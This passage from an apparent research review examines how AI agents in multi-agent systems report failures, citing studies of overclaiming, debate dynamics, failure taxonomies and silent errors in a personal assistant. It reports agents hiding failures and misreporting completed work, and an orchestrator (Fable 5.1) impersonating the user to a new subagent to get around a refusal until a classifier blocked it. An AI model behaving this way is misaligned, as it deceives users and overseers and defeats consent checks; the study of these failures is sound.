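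Training against deception seems to have carried over only in part so far. In Guo and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained against deception, reported the problem every time a file didn't exist. When it had no download tool, it hid the failure in 72.5% of cases, no better than the average. In OverclaimBench, the later GPT-5.6 models overclaimed in 48.4% of their incomplete reviews and misled in 93.6%. These reviews are tedious but possible to finish, so a model that has learned to admit that a task is impossible may not have learned to admit that it stopped halfway.

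These results don't show that the training failed, because neither study compared a model with an otherwise identical one that lacked the training. Without it, the models might have done worse. OpenAI may also have changed the training method between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6.

Smyth and colleagues argue that a narrow correction is unlikely to be enough, because the pressure to appear successful is present throughout this stage of training. They recommend comparing reports with the full record and measuring their accuracy separately from success at the task. Yang and colleagues propose doing this by having an evaluator score three reports on the same record of work: one that overstates the work, one that is accurate and one that hedges everything. All three should get the same credit for the task, but only the accurate one should get full marks for reporting.

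The hedged version is included because an agent can avoid false claims by claiming nothing. A search agent that reported "the figures may be incomplete" after every search would never overclaim, but its warnings would not help an orchestrator find the three missing years. Yang and colleagues also point out that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to write false reports that the detector doesn't catch.

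## Experiments on how orchestrators use reports and stated confidence

An accurate failure report improves the final output only if the orchestrator gives it enough weight, and a false report does less harm if the orchestrator notices that something is wrong. Experiments from 2026 suggest that many models do both poorly. They keep believing an unreliable source, and they side with the majority when only one agent has the decisive fact. Agents' stated confidence is also a poor guide to who is right, especially after they have discussed the question. Most of this evidence comes from groups of peer agents, so it applies only indirectly to orchestrators.

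### A scout that lies

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can work out that one of its sources is unreliable. An agent, the listener, makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it can't observe, such as which route to take. It depends on four scripted scouts, each of which reports on part of the world, for instance the speed of a route. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that affect the decision. Nobody tells the listener that a source might be unreliable.

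The listener can still identify the liar because the scouts' reports overlap. For example, one scout might report that the coast road is clear while two others who cover it report a traffic jam. After a few conflicts like this, the listener has good reason to ignore the first scout. Anthropic compared the models with two simple rules. One always averages all the reports, and the other drops the liar's reports as soon as two other scouts have contradicted it.

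Anthropic repeated the test with different rates of lying. As the rate rose, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62. Across the test's scenarios, newer models scored closer to an ideal listener that always identifies the liar.

The test was easy in one respect, because an orchestrator usually gives each specialist a different part of the task, so a false report often contradicts no other report. In the heat-deaths example, only one agent searched for the yearly counts. A second search agent would have given the orchestrator something to compare, but it would have repeated the same work and helped only if it had found the missing years. Omissions are also harder to catch than lies. The orchestrator wouldn't notice a conflict between "I collected the yearly figures" and another agent's figure for 2018 unless it compared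 the two sets year by year.

### A fact that only one agent knows

The second experiment tests the opposite skill, taking a point seriously when only one agent raises it. Four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates, investments or properties. The facts they all share favour the worse option, but individual agents hold further facts that should settle the choice in favour of the better one. Psychologists who study human groups call this kind of task a hidden profile.

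In an invented version, four agents are choosing between two houses. All four know that the first house is cheaper and closer to the station. Only one has read the survey, which found that the first house's foundations are failing. If that agent mentions the survey and the others give it proper weight, the group chooses the second house.

Anthropic ran 400 episodes with each model and counted a success when most of the group voted for the better option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly in nearly every case, so the models could weigh the facts once they had them. Four agents voting at random would reach a majority for the better option in 31% of episodes (5/16, since a tie doesn't count). Groups of most of the models therefore did little better than random voting, and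 some did worse.

These low scores apply to cases in which the shared facts support the wrong answer. In ordinary tasks, the shared facts more often support the right answer, and a group that follows them does well. The scores also combine two mistakes that both happen in human groups. The agent with the survey may never mention it, or may mention it but fail to change the others' minds. In a system with an orchestrator, the first would be an omission by the specialist and the second a misjudgement by the orchestrator, and they need different remedies.

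### Why more suspicion doesn't help

A developer might respond to the lying scout by telling the orchestrator to distrust any report that disagrees with the rest. This would protect against the scout, but the orchestrator would also ignore the agent that had read the survey. Telling it to take dissent more seriously would help it listen to that agent but leave it more exposed to the scout. Anthropic therefore argues that no single setting for how much the orchestrator trusts dissenting reports can fix both problems.

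A simple calculation shows how little an orchestrator can gain just by changing how often it sides with a lone dissenter. Suppose one specialist often disagrees with three others and is right in half of these cases. If the orchestrator sides with the lone specialist in a share t of cases, whether or not that specialist is right, the orchestrator is correct in t of the cases where the specialist is right and 1 − t of the cases where it is wrong. The average is 50% whatever the value of t. If the orchestrator can tell whether the specialist is right 90% of the time, and acts accordingly, it is correct in 90% of cases.

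The lying scout contradicted what other scouts had observed for themselves, whereas the agent with the survey added an observation that the others lacked and contradicted none of theirs. An orchestrator can see this difference only if each report states what the specialist looked at. In the heat-deaths example, several specialists worked from the same eight rows, so a lone warning about three missing heatwave years should have outweighed their agreement.

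Agreement among copies of one model is even weaker evidence, because they tend to make the same choices and the same mistakes. In an early version of a different experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents at once to build a game, and 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code.

According to Anthropic, all the models it tested understand in the abstract that sources have their own interests and that a consensus isn't necessarily evidence, but they don't tend to act on this unprompted. The listener in the scout test got no warning, so its scores don't show how much a warning would help. A general instruction to be suspicious would only make the listener less trusting of every report. An instruction to compare overlapping reports and ask what each one is based on is more likely to improve both results.

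### What separates failed debates from successful ones

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined what happens to correct information in a group of agents. They ran 7,300 tasks, including medical, financial and ethical questions, questions that require several facts, and programming problems. Three to seven agents worked on each task. The agents used openly available models, ranging from small Llama and Mistral models to gpt-oss-120b.

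In most of the tasks without code, the agents first answered independently and stated their confidence. They then read one another's answers, confidence and explanations, and could revise their own answers for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed at the end, a moderator chose an answer. Language models labelled the errors in 3,211 failed debates that had lasted more than one round, and in 500 successful ones for comparison.

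| Kind of error | Successful debates with this error | Failed debates with this error |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Recovery | 37% | 94% |

Even among successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one mistake. Successful and failed debates differed most in how often agents kept to a wrong interpretation after someone had offered a correction or an alternative. This type of recovery error appeared in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones.

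The contrast is partly a result of the method. Pitre and colleagues define a recovery failure as a failure to repair an error or keep the better answer, so a debate that ends with a wrong answer will almost always include one. The labelling prompts also differed. The prompt for failed debates assumed that something had gone wrong, while the one for successful debates hid the outcome and picked up more minor faults. The equal rates of reasoning errors may therefore hide a real difference.

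Counts of right and wrong answers, which don't depend on these labels, support the main conclusion. Groups kept the right answer about 91% of the time when most agents started with it, but recovered in only about 34% of cases when most started with a wrong one. Correct minorities also lost more often as groups grew. In cases where a minority had either started with the correct answer against a wrong majority or been overridden, the group ended up right about 41% of the time with three agents and about 12% with seven.

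Pitre and colleagues tested what reduces failures by comparing runs that used the same questions and differed in only one feature. Letting agents retrieve relevant text reduced the failure rate most, from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts. Increasing the group from three agents to seven made no significant difference, and giving agents explicit roles, such as sceptic or verifier, had no detectable effect.

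On financial questions, where agents with and without roles both had tools, adding roles changed the raw scores by between −4 and +2 percentage points. The gap was larger on HotpotQA, one of the two sets, where three agents with roles answered 71% of questions correctly, compared with 39% for three agents that had only the question. That gap seems to contradict the finding about roles, but the roles included a retriever and an evidence reader, so these agents probably had the evidence as well. Three agents with tools and no roles scored 74%.

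### How far debates resemble delegation

Debate among equals differs from delegation because debaters all work on the same question and can change their answers after reading one another's. Specialists usually don't see one another's reports, so they can't drift into agreement that way, and a single agent decides what to do with all the reports. Anthropic similarly observes that agents already work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with clear inputs and outputs, but do worse as long-lived peers.

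Some runs of the debates included a supervisor, the closest thing they had to an orchestrator. It reviewed the agents' answers, asked follow-up questions, gave guidance and made the final decision when necessary. The supervisor reduced how often groups switched back and forth between answers, but not how often they failed. On general multiple-choice questions, groups of three and five agents both scored 68% with a supervisor, compared with 67% and 62% without one. On medical questions, both scored 58% with a supervisor, compared with 65% and 63% without one. Each run had only about 100 questions, so differences of this size could easily be chance.

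The labels also give a rough idea of how often orchestration went wrong. In 348 of the 3,211 failed debates (11%), the moderator or supervisor didn't ask the right questions, insist on checks or preserve a correction. In 219 (7%), the last step produced a wrong answer even though the agents' messages pointed to a better one. These counts suggest that poor final selection is a real problem but accounts for a fairly small share of failures, at least in debates.

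### When an agent answers "unknown"

When an agent in the debates gave no definite answer, Pitre and colleagues recorded its response as UNKNOWN. This resembles an explicit failure, and it happened at least once in 46.3% of debates. In 50.4% of these cases, the same agent gave a definite answer in the next round. The rate was 75% on financial questions but 10.7% on medical ones.

A definite answer isn't necessarily better than abstaining, since the agent may have copied it from another agent. In 739 of the failed debates (23%), the group never found a good answer after an agent had abstained. This pattern was more common in failed debates with seven agents (37.3%) than in the others (20.9%).

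UNKNOWN responses also carried less information than a good failure report, because 36.9% of them were blank, which could reflect either doubt or a technical fault. Most of the rest contained reasoning but no conclusion.

Still, software can easily recognise an abstention. In a separate set of 304 debates, Pitre and colleagues tried a rule that issued a warning whenever an agent abstained. The rule gave advance warning of 92% of the debates in which an abstention went unresolved, and 74% of its warnings were correct. A harness could use such a rule to start another search before the group settles on an answer.

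### Is stated confidence a useful guide?

A specialist's stated confidence may be too high overall, or it may fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. An orchestrator could correct the first problem by learning from past results how often answers given with "90%" confidence are right, but this would not correct the second.

The debates had both problems, though the second only partly. Pitre and colleagues report these averages, and the first-round figures are calculated by subtracting the average increase from them.

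| | Debates that ended right | Debates that ended wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round (calculated) | 87.6% | 78.9% | 8.7 points |
| Increase during the debate | 5.5 points | 10.5 points | |
| Final round | 93.1% | 89.3% | 3.8 points |

Both final averages for stated confidence are around 90%, yet only 51% of all 7,300 runs ended with a right answer. The runs include programming tasks, for which agents may not have stated their confidence, but this is not enough to explain the gap. An orchestrator that followed the checking rule and trusted these confidence figures would skip many checks it should make.

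Discussion made the agents' confidence a less reliable guide to whether they were right. Their confidence rose in debates that ended with the right answer, but it rose nearly twice as much in those that ended with a wrong one. If the averages cover the same debates, this more than halved the difference in confidence between the two groups. An orchestrator should therefore ask specialists for their confidence before they see one another's answers. Designs in which specialists can't communicate already meet this condition.

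Agents also became more confident after changing their answers, by 10.6 points in debates that ended with the right answer and by 7.4 points even in those that ended with the wrong one.

Pitre and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on self-reported confidence alone to decide which agent to trust or when to stop. The figures support this, though confidence may still be useful, since it was somewhat higher in debates that reached the right answer. The figures also don't measure each agent's calibration exactly, because the analysis compares agents' confidence with the result of the whole debate. An agent that was rightly confident but lost the vote counts as confident in a debate that reached the wrong answer.

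Stronger models can also state more confidence than they seem to have. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a review of more than a million training transcripts, which found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about, or gave a different answer from the one it had settled on in its reasoning. People who tried early versions also complained of overconfident claims that the model later withdrew. A specialist with this habit would send the orchestrator a definite answer without mentioning its doubts.

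The debates don't show whether passing confidence on improves the final answer, because Pitre and colleagues report no comparison with runs in which agents couldn't see one another's confidence. In the small experiments by Ao and colleagues and by Chu and Shen, stated probabilities worked better than prose on one task and worse than concrete details on another. In the heat-deaths task, an orchestrator that received "70% confident" would know that something might be wrong, but not that three heatwave years were missing.

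### Fields, prose and evidence

A report can be a set of fields, a prose summary or a short message with a link to the full evidence. One advantage of fields is that ordinary software can act on them. Pitre and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict problems in agents' debates one round before the problems began. It used only the agents' answers, how these changed and how confident the agents were, without their explanations. The researchers compared it with GPT-4.1 mini, an older language model, which was given all the messages up to that point. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted whether a debate would have a given problem.

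| Problem | No warnings at all | Language model reading the messages | Statistical model using only the fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing too early without checking | 56% | 53% | 66% |
| Failing to resolve a disagreement | 55% | 52% | 58% |
| Failing to recover after an UNKNOWN | 69% | 81% | 89% |

The comparison favours the statistical model because it was trained on labelled debates, while GPT-4.1 mini got only short definitions. A stronger language model might do better. Pitre and colleagues also measured only the accuracy of the warnings, not whether acting on them improves the final answer. The result does show that a few simple fields can contain useful signs of trouble.

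A specialist writing in prose can mention an unexpected doubt that a report's fixed fields don't cover, but a longer explanation doesn't mean the answer is better. In three of the question sets, correct answers came with shorter explanations, so an orchestrator that treats detail as a sign of care could favour the wrong specialist.

Access to evidence has the strongest support, because retrieval halved the failure rate in the debates. However, that experiment compared having evidence with not having it, and didn't test whether a link works better than a summary. A link helps only if the orchestrator opens it and uses what it finds. Agents ignored a relevant result or didn't share it in 300 of the failed debates, and misread one in only 14. If the labels are roughly right, making evidence harder to overlook would help more than making it easier to understand.

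The timing of the evidence may matter too. Agents that had agreed too early were then 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result as agents at the same stage of other debates. Pitre and colleagues caution that this doesn't show causation, since hard questions might lead to both problems. But it is a reason to put missing data and contrary evidence at the top of a report, so that the orchestrator sees them before it settles on an answer.

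A structured report on the heat-deaths search could also link to the record of refused requests, which the orchestrator would need to open only to check the stated cause. Comparing the formats directly would require an experiment like the one described earlier, in which the search stays the same and only the report changes.

### Passing on claims without checking them

Smyth and colleagues quoted an admission in Opus 5's system card, published in July 2026, that the model can pass on specialists' claims without verifying them. Before publishing the card, Anthropic asked another of its models, Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the section on Opus 5's behaviour with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 replied that the draft left out how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, and cited internal reports and preliminary measurements of the problem.

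Anthropic published the review, called it "broadly reasonable" and said it planned to include tests with several agents in future. It gave no rate and didn't describe the measurements. The statement is therefore good evidence that the problem occurs, but not of how often it occurs or whether the unchecked claims were usually true. It also makes it more plausible that the undisclosed gaps in OverclaimBench's delegated reviews arose because orchestrators repeated what their specialists had told them.

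Opus 5 did very well on related tests in which it could check the original material itself. In one, Anthropic gave it a dataset and existing analysis code, with a planted flaw such as missing values or code that turned broken measurements into zeros. It found the flaw every time. In another, a teammate gave it a command that wouldn't have worked and asked for something similar. Opus 5 nearly always read the documentation before running anything.

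These results suggest that the model can check a claim when the evidence is in front of it. An orchestrator often has only the specialist's account and has to decide to look at the evidence itself. The planted flaws were also fairly obvious. An orchestrator is more likely to question a file with blank cells for 2018, 2022 and 2025 than a tidy file with eight complete rows.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) acknowledged that its automated tests of behaviour still had "relatively thin coverage of multi-agent scenarios". It also described an orchestrator that understood a specialist's report but misused it. A user had told Fable 5.1 to "post" a code review. The specialist refused to post it without a direct order from the user, because a message from another agent didn't count as consent.

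Fable 5.1 then started a new specialist and wrote the task message as if it were the user, claiming to have written the review personally and telling the specialist not to ask for confirmation again. The earlier specialist had clearly reported its refusal and the reason for it, and the orchestrator used that reason to write a message that would avoid another refusal. A classifier in the harness blocked the command. Anthropic found similar attempts to work around a safety check in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

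## Failures observed in traces and running systems

Some researchers study naturally occurring failures, either by collecting traces (records of a run's messages, tool calls and results) or by following a system in daily use. This can reveal kinds of failure that no experimenter would have thought to inject. But someone has to decide what caused each failure, and experts who read the same trace don't always agree.

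In one collection of traces, agents that dealt with websites, files or code made about half or more of the decisive mistakes. Over 4,000 automated tests missed the silent failures in a personal assistant in daily use, and a person reading the output found most of them.

### Fourteen types of failure

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is a widely used list of 14 failure types. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by analysing 150 traces with the help of expert annotators. The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). A language model then applied the types to a larger collection, which in the latest version contains 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

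Six of the types concern reporting or checking:

| Type | What happens | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Information withholding | An agent has information that another agent needs but doesn't share it | 0.8% |
| Ignored input | An agent disregards what another agent has told it | 1.9% |
| No request for clarification | An agent continues although its task is unclear | 6.8% |
| Premature termination | An agent stops before the task is complete | 6.2% |
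| No or incomplete verification | The agents don't check the result, or check only part of it | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | A check approves a wrong result | 9.1% |

In one example of withholding information, a supervisor told another agent to log in to a phone app with an email address. The agent read in the app's documentation that the username had to be a phone number. Without telling the supervisor, it tried the email address anyway and got an error.

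The two verification types account for 17.3% of failures, while withholding and ignored input together account for 2.7%. These shares don't by themselves show that developers should improve checks before reports, because the same run can fit several types. In the heat-deaths example, the search agent withheld the refusals, and the orchestrator failed to count the rows. The share for each type depends partly on which of these mistakes the labeller notices.

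Agents may also withhold information more often in other designs. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a later taxonomy, notes that agents in the systems behind MAST share an orchestrator and a workspace. Agents that can read the same material have less to withhold than specialists with separate contexts.

The MAST traces come from older models, such as GPT-4o. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same types to runs with newer ones. Incorrect verification showed the largest difference between failed and successful runs:

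| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Newer models therefore still approve wrong results. But part of the difference follows from the definition, as with the recovery errors in Pitre and colleagues' debates. The overall shares in the newer paper are the same as those of Cemri and colleagues, so they can't show whether the mix of failures has changed.

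*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that had to estimate a probability. The earlier agents found little substantial evidence, but the later ones didn't check for this, and the chain produced a confident figure that hid the problem.

### Deciding which agent to blame

To repair a system, a developer needs to know which agent went wrong and when. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attributed each failed run in the TraceElephant benchmark to one agent and one decisive step, the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable.

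The mistake blamed for a failed run isn't always the first one. Suppose a search agent invents a fact and a verifier later approves it. If the verifier's job was to catch such errors, the run could still have succeeded until that approval, so the verifier gets the blame.

Which agent is at fault therefore depends on how the developer has assigned responsibilities. If the orchestrator in the heat-deaths example had instructions to check that the file covered all eleven years, it would be at fault for skipping the check. Without those instructions, the fault would probably lie with the search agent, even if the messages were identical.

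Nobody can test every way a run might have continued, so annotators have to judge when failure became inevitable. Three people with experience debugging such systems labelled the traces. Before discussion, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed the uncertain cases until all three agreed.

The 220 failures came from 380 runs of three systems:

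| System | Design | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent | Assembles a new team of agents for each task | 85 of 147 |
| Magentic-One | An orchestrator with a fixed set of specialists | 91 of 149 |
| SWE-Agent | A single agent, with planning and tool use treated as separate components | 44 of 84 |

The first two systems worked on general research and web tasks, and the third repaired software. Agents that handled websites, files or code caused about half or more of the failures. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest this is because websites and files often return something unexpected. Orchestrators and planners caused 18% to 29% of the failures, often because they divided the task badly or chose the wrong agent.

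These shares don't show that a search agent is more likely than an orchestrator to make a mistake at any given step, because the search agent may take more steps. They also don't show how often the responsible agent reported a problem. A search agent could get the blame for a failed run whether it admitted or hid that it couldn't open a page.

### Automatic blame

Long traces take people a lot of time to read, so Chen, Wang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could identify the agent responsible for a failure and the decisive step. They gave it tools for inspecting the trace, along with the correct answer to the original task or, for software repairs, the test results. The table shows how often it was right.

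| Information available to the model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and a description of the task and system | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |

The inputs matter because a list of outputs shows the order of events but not what information each agent received. Suppose a writing agent leaves out a warning about three missing years. Its output would look the same whether it ignored the warning in its task message or the orchestrator failed to pass the warning on.

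Rerunning part of the task helped a little. The model first names up to three suspected mistakes. The system then runs again up to each suspected step, where the method changes the input to steer the agent away from the mistake, and the model observes the next three steps. This raised accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7% for the agent and from 30.3% to 33.3% for the step. The gain for the step means about two more runs judged correctly in each of the three systems.

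Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. The model identified the step containing the decisive mistake in 8% of cases when that step was in the first third of the run, and in 52% when it was in the last third. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble until a search fails much later, and the failed search then looks like the cause.

The test gave GPT-4o the correct answer to the task, which an orchestrator in ordinary use doesn't have. Without that answer, accuracy fell to 59.1% for identifying the agent at fault and 26.1% for identifying the step. An orchestrator that relied on this method to decide which specialist should redo its work would often choose the wrong one, although newer models may do better than GPT-4o, which is old.

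### How an error page became a platform crisis

Benchmark traces cover short tasks with known answers. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) instead documents silent failures in a personal assistant that Wu built and uses every day. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends Wu the results through messaging apps.

One nightly job looks for connections among about 290 saved notes. In the first stage, a model extracts findings from the notes. In the second, a model combines the findings into a digest, much as an orchestrator combines specialists' reports. One night, the job went wrong like this:

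1. Text from a web page contained a malformed character. The program failed while writing its request to the model, which left the request incomplete.
2. The software that passes requests to the model rejected it with an HTTP 400 error, the standard code for a bad request.
3. The first stage wrote this error to the same output channel as its findings.
4. The program that collected the findings saved everything from that channel, so its store filled with lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
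5. The second-stage model received these lines as findings and looked for a connection between them. It wrote an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.
6. The assistant sent the analysis to Wu as a routine digest.

There was no such crisis. Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible", because the system turns an error into believable text. An orchestrator that received the raw error lines might have recognised them as errors, but a reader of the finished digest had no sign that anything had gone wrong. Claude Code used to return error messages as findings, which created the same risk.

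Wu made several repairs, including removing malformed characters and warning the model about polluted input. The most important was adding `>&2` to the logging command, which sent log messages to a separate error channel so that the program no longer collected them as findings.

Wu argues that the system was at fault and that the model only did what it was trained to do, which is to write fluent text about whatever is in its context. That is a good reason to repair the channel first. But the model's response also mattered, because reporting that "the findings consist of error messages" would have made the failure explicit.

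Three other incidents also ended in invented content. In one, the assistant saved an automatic alert in the chat history as if it were an ordinary message. When Wu asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with made-up instructions for fixing the computer. In another, the assistant announced the public release of a version of Wu's software that existed only in an internal changelog.

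The third invention came from a simple program, not a model. When a weekly review job failed to get an answer from its model, the program filled the review with leftover headings. The job's status file still recorded that a model had written the review, because the code always set that field to true. The result looked plausible enough that nobody noticed the problem for weeks.

### Eight weeks of silent failures

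Wu documented 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026. In each, something was wrong for a time while all the automatic indicators showed a healthy system. Across them, Wu counted at least 28 separate cases in which an error never reached a person in a usable form.

| Cause | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The live computer behaved differently from the test environment | 1 | A monitoring script was down for seven days because of unusual text |
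| The design relied on a false assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| An error, or the reason for it, got lost | 5 | An alert gave an error code but not the cause |
| A model or program invented content | 4 | The Hugging Face crisis |
| Someone missed a setup step, or a diagnostic tool didn't work | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

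In the example where the reason for a failure was lost, an evening digest failed two days in a row. The assistant's backup model provider had refused the request because daytime jobs had used up the free allowance. Three pieces of software then handled the error, and each passed on less of the explanation. Wu received the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" and could tell from it that the digest had failed, but not that it needed another provider or a larger allowance.

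The incidents went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. The 13-hour failure began when an agent saved some notes in a file that had a special meaning for the assistant's software. As a result, the model answered every message with a code for "nothing to report", and the software removed the code before sending the reply, so Wu received no answers.

In the 60-day failure, backups to an external drive stopped working because the operating system denied access. The tools Wu used to investigate were also denied access and returned empty results, which the investigation recorded as normal. Wu changed the tools to record denied access separately from an empty result.

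A person reading the assistant's output discovered roughly 70% of the silent failures, from clues such as a digest that looked shallow or an expected message that hadn't arrived. The system's 4,286 code tests and 827 configuration checks passed during most of the incidents. Wu's selection of incidents partly explains this, because a failure that a test caught in time would not have been silent. The 70% figure may be unusually high because Wu set aside half an hour a week to read the output critically.

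### Which defences held

Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the automatic checks in place before each one could have caught it. Those checks could not have fully prevented any of the 15, though they might have given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. After the repairs, new checks would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15.

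Wu selected incidents that the indicators missed, which makes the zero less surprising. The 13 is more useful, but it applies to known failures. After an error has ended up in a digest, a developer can require a separate channel for error messages, but this won't help with faults nobody has anticipated.

Fixing a fault only where it appeared did not stop it from recurring elsewhere. Wu fixed a missing line in one script, and two days later an automatic tool introduced the same mistake into eight others. Wu therefore turned some lessons into written rules, and then into programs that search all the code for violations. By the end of the study, none of the faults these programs check for had returned, but the period was short and some of the programs were new.

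The checks could fail silently too. For months, 67 of them ran no code and reported success every time. Wu found them after starting to test each new check by injecting the fault it should detect. Developers could test checks on specialists' reports in the same way.

Wu also gave the models stricter instructions against inventing content and labelled sources by reliability. In one job, suspicious patterns such as long chains of supposed causes became 53% to 92% less common. These figures measure the style of the text more than its truth, because a model can invent a fact without using any of those patterns.

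Wu's account is unusually detailed, and the incident reports are public. But Wu and Claude, Anthropic's model, developed the system, classified the incidents and wrote the paper, with no independent reviewer. The counts come from one assistant with one attentive owner, so they can't show how common such failures are elsewhere.

### What users notice

To cover more systems, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI and coding for *Babysitting AI Agents*. A language model searched the posts for complaints about how agents had carried out a task. It found 6,623 descriptions of failures in 4,367 posts and sorted the failures into 23 types.

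The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that an agent kept running without making progress. Agents misreported their own actions in 10.3% of complaints, stopped too early in 4.5%, and overstated their confidence in 3.6%. One user received a report that an agent had finished updating 15 files, and later discovered that it hadn't updated one of them.

These are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents misreport their work. People are more likely to post about a failure that annoyed or surprised them. When Mittal and colleagues checked the language model against human labels, about 95% of the failures it identified matched the labels, but it missed about a third of the failures that people found.

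The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. They first asked each person to describe a failure from memory, and only 36 described a specific one that fitted the definition. These answers covered 14 of the 23 types. Each person then read short scenarios for five types and said whether they had experienced something similar. With these reminders, every type was recognised by at least one person.

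Neither memory nor Reddit was a good guide to which failures users had experienced. The types they recalled most often were not the ones they recognised most often in the scenarios. For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it at the start. The ranking on Reddit was also unrelated to the ranking in the survey.

Users also generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice. Across the 23 types, the correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61. Misreported actions were among the types that users considered both serious and hard to notice. These ratings are opinions about scenarios and don't measure how many failures users detect. Users may also rate a failure as more serious because it would be hard to notice.

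Only 4 of 17 people said that an agent had appeared to succeed without doing the real job, for instance by skipping a failing test. The true number could be higher, because someone who has never noticed a failure will usually say they have never experienced it. Consistent with this, more users reported experiencing the types of failure that they found easier to notice.

After agents misrepresented their work, users often started checking the results themselves. One participant stopped relying on an agent's summary of its changes and now inspects the changes before accepting them.

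### Failures that remain out of sight

These researchers would each see the heat-deaths example differently. In a benchmark, the grader would have the true trend and would mark the run as a failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues could then trace the wrong answer back to the missing years. If the missing years had been ordinary, the run might have passed despite the incomplete report, in which case their collection of failed runs wouldn't include it.

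In ordinary use, there would be no grader, so Wu would find the error only by noticing something odd about the output, and the false trend looks reasonable. Wu acknowledges that the results exclude any failure still silent when the study ended, so even the 60-day maximum may be too low. A user who believed the trend would have no failure to report on Reddit or in a survey.

Researchers could find some of these failures by randomly sampling runs that appear successful and checking specialists' reports against the full records and original sources. Yang and colleagues did something similar for coding agents, though those agents reported to users. Checking reports to orchestrators in the same way would show how often specialists leave out failures, and comparing those reports with the final outputs would show how often users are told about the failures that specialists do report.
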